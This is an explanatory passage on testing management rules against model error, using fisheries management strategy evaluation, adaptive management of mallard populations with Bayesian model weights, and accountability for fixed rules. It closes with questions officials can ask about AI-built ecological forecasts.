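Fisheries scientists have a way of preparing for the possibility that every available model is wrong. In management strategy evaluation, they test a whole way of managing a fishery on a computer before anyone uses it at sea:

1. Scientists build several simulated fish stocks that differ in ways that matter, such as how fast the fish grow or how many die naturally.
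2. They generate survey and catch data from each stock, with the errors that real data contain.
3. They give only these data to the assessment model, which estimates how many fish there are.
4. They apply a fixed rule that turns the estimate into a catch limit.
5. They remove the catch from the simulated stock, including any illegal catch, and let the stock grow for another year.
6. They repeat the cycle for decades, many times over, and compare rules by catch, stability and the risk of collapse.

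Managers then adopt a rule that does acceptably well across the simulated stocks, including those that the assessment model gets wrong.

The harvest rule with the highest predicted catch may be a poor choice if the stock estimates could be wrong. Suppose a fish stock of 500,000 tonnes follows the logistic growth model, with r at 0.4 and K at 1 million tonnes. If the estimates are correct, a rule that allows a catch of 20% of the estimated stock each year gives a steady 100,000 tonnes a year, while catches under a 10% rule settle at 75,000. But if assessments always put the stock at twice its true size, as Canada's assessments of northern cod sometimes did, the 20% rule removes 40% of the real stock each year, and fewer than 100,000 tonnes remain after 20 years. The 10% rule removes 20%, and the stock stays at 500,000 tonnes. Managers who choose the 10% rule give up 25,000 tonnes of catch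 a year if the estimates are right, but avoid a collapse if they are badly wrong.

Scientists at the International Whaling Commission developed much of this approach in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They tested rules on simulated whale populations with biased surveys and false catch records. The Commission accepted the resulting procedure in 1994 but has not used it to set commercial catches, because its moratorium on commercial whaling remains in place.

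The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna adopted a tested rule in 2011. The estimated breeding stock rose from about 10% of its unfished level in 2009 to about 20% in 2020. Quota cuts shortly before the rule took effect also contributed to the increase.

An AI-built model could serve as the assessment in step 3 or as one of the simulated stocks in step 1. If the same AI system builds both, they may share an error that the test will not reveal. Scientists would also have to repeat the test whenever the agency replaces its assessment model, because a rule that works despite one model's errors may fail with a different model. The need to retest could limit how often it makes sense to update a model, even if AI can write a new one overnight.

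The reef agency could test its 20% threshold for sending the vessel in a similar way. It would simulate outbreaks, surveys, forecasts and culls over 20 years, then check whether using that threshold still saved coral when the forecasts were too high or the culls less effective than expected.

### Adaptive management

Testing in advance can cover only the errors that someone thought of. Adaptive management uses the results of each decision to improve the next one. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023) describes it as a cycle of planning, acting and adapting that accounts for how decisions affect outcomes.

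US duck hunting provides one of the longest-running examples. In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service began using four rival models of the mallard population. They differed on whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or partly replace them, and on how strongly crowding reduces breeding. The agency gives each model a weight, uses the weighted models to choose the season's rules, counts the ducks the following spring and updates the weights:

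new weight = (old weight × probability the model gave to the count) / (sum of the same product for all models)

Suppose two models each start with a weight of 0.5. If the first gave the observed count a probability of 0.3 and the second gave it 0.1, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Managers do not have to agree in advance on which model is right, because repeated counts gradually shift weight to the one that predicts better.

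Few agencies have done adaptive management well. In 1997 the ecologist Carl Walters reviewed 25 attempts to plan it for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and only two of those had a sound statistical design. In 2013 Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer found 1,336 articles on adaptive management of ecosystems, but only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data.

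Learning costs money and sometimes harms wildlife. Comparing culled reefs with unculled ones would take years of surveys, and a new director could cancel them to save money. According to the workshop report, climate change and other outside influences can also alter an ecosystem during the cycle. AI can speed up the modelling, but the starfish breeding cycle will still limit the agency to one season of results a year.

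The poor record is a reason to plan modestly. The reef agency could start with one question, such as how much coral a cull saves, choose a few comparison reefs, and set aside money for monitoring before the first trip.

### Do fixed rules hide responsibility?

Adopting a rule in advance may seem to let officials escape blame. A minister could say that "the rule set the quota", much as another might blame the model. The problem of many hands also arises again, because the people who tested and adopted the rule may have left by then.

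This can happen, but a published rule also shows who is responsible before anything goes wrong. If the reef agency publishes its threshold along with C, L and e, dive operators can see who adopted the rule and how much the agency thinks their reef is worth, and they can object before an outbreak. When an officer decides each case separately, outsiders may never learn what value the officer gave to a reef, and that value may change in response to the most recent complaint.

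A rule also makes departures from it easier to see. In 1989, Canada's minister set the northern cod quota above the target, and because there was a target, we can see exactly how much of the quota was the minister's choice.

Officials should sometimes depart from a rule. If a cyclone has just destroyed most of the coral on a reef, there is much less left to lose than the rule assumes, and the vessel should probably go elsewhere. The rule should name the person who can set it aside, require that person to give a written reason, and set a date for review. A fixed rule makes officials more accountable only if it meets these conditions.

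### Questions to ask about a machine-built forecast

An official who receives a forecast from an AI-built model does not need to read the code to ask these questions.

- **Is this number a probability?** The official cannot compare a score such as "outbreak potential" with a decision threshold until someone has checked how often outbreaks follow each score.
- **How often did the event happen after earlier forecasts like this one?** In the reef example, poor calibration turned an expected gain of 10 per trip into a loss of 20.
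- **Which simple baselines does the model beat, how far ahead and in what conditions?** Most of the lake models lost to a seasonal average, and the better ones usually lost their advantage within a month.
- **What cost, loss and effectiveness does the threshold assume, and who chose them?** Halving the effectiveness of a cull doubles the threshold, and the value of the loss is the accountable official's choice.
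- **Would a credible model with a different structure lead to a different action?** If not, the agency can act without settling which model is right.
- **What could we find out first, and would the answer arrive in time?** A survey costing 5 raised the expected gain from 10 to 35.
- **Has anyone tested our decision rule with the model's estimates badly wrong?** A catch of 20% looked best until the estimates were twice the real stock.
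- **What will we measure afterwards, and what result would make us change course?** Most adaptive management projects in the 2013 review had published no monitoring data, so outsiders had little evidence of whether they worked.
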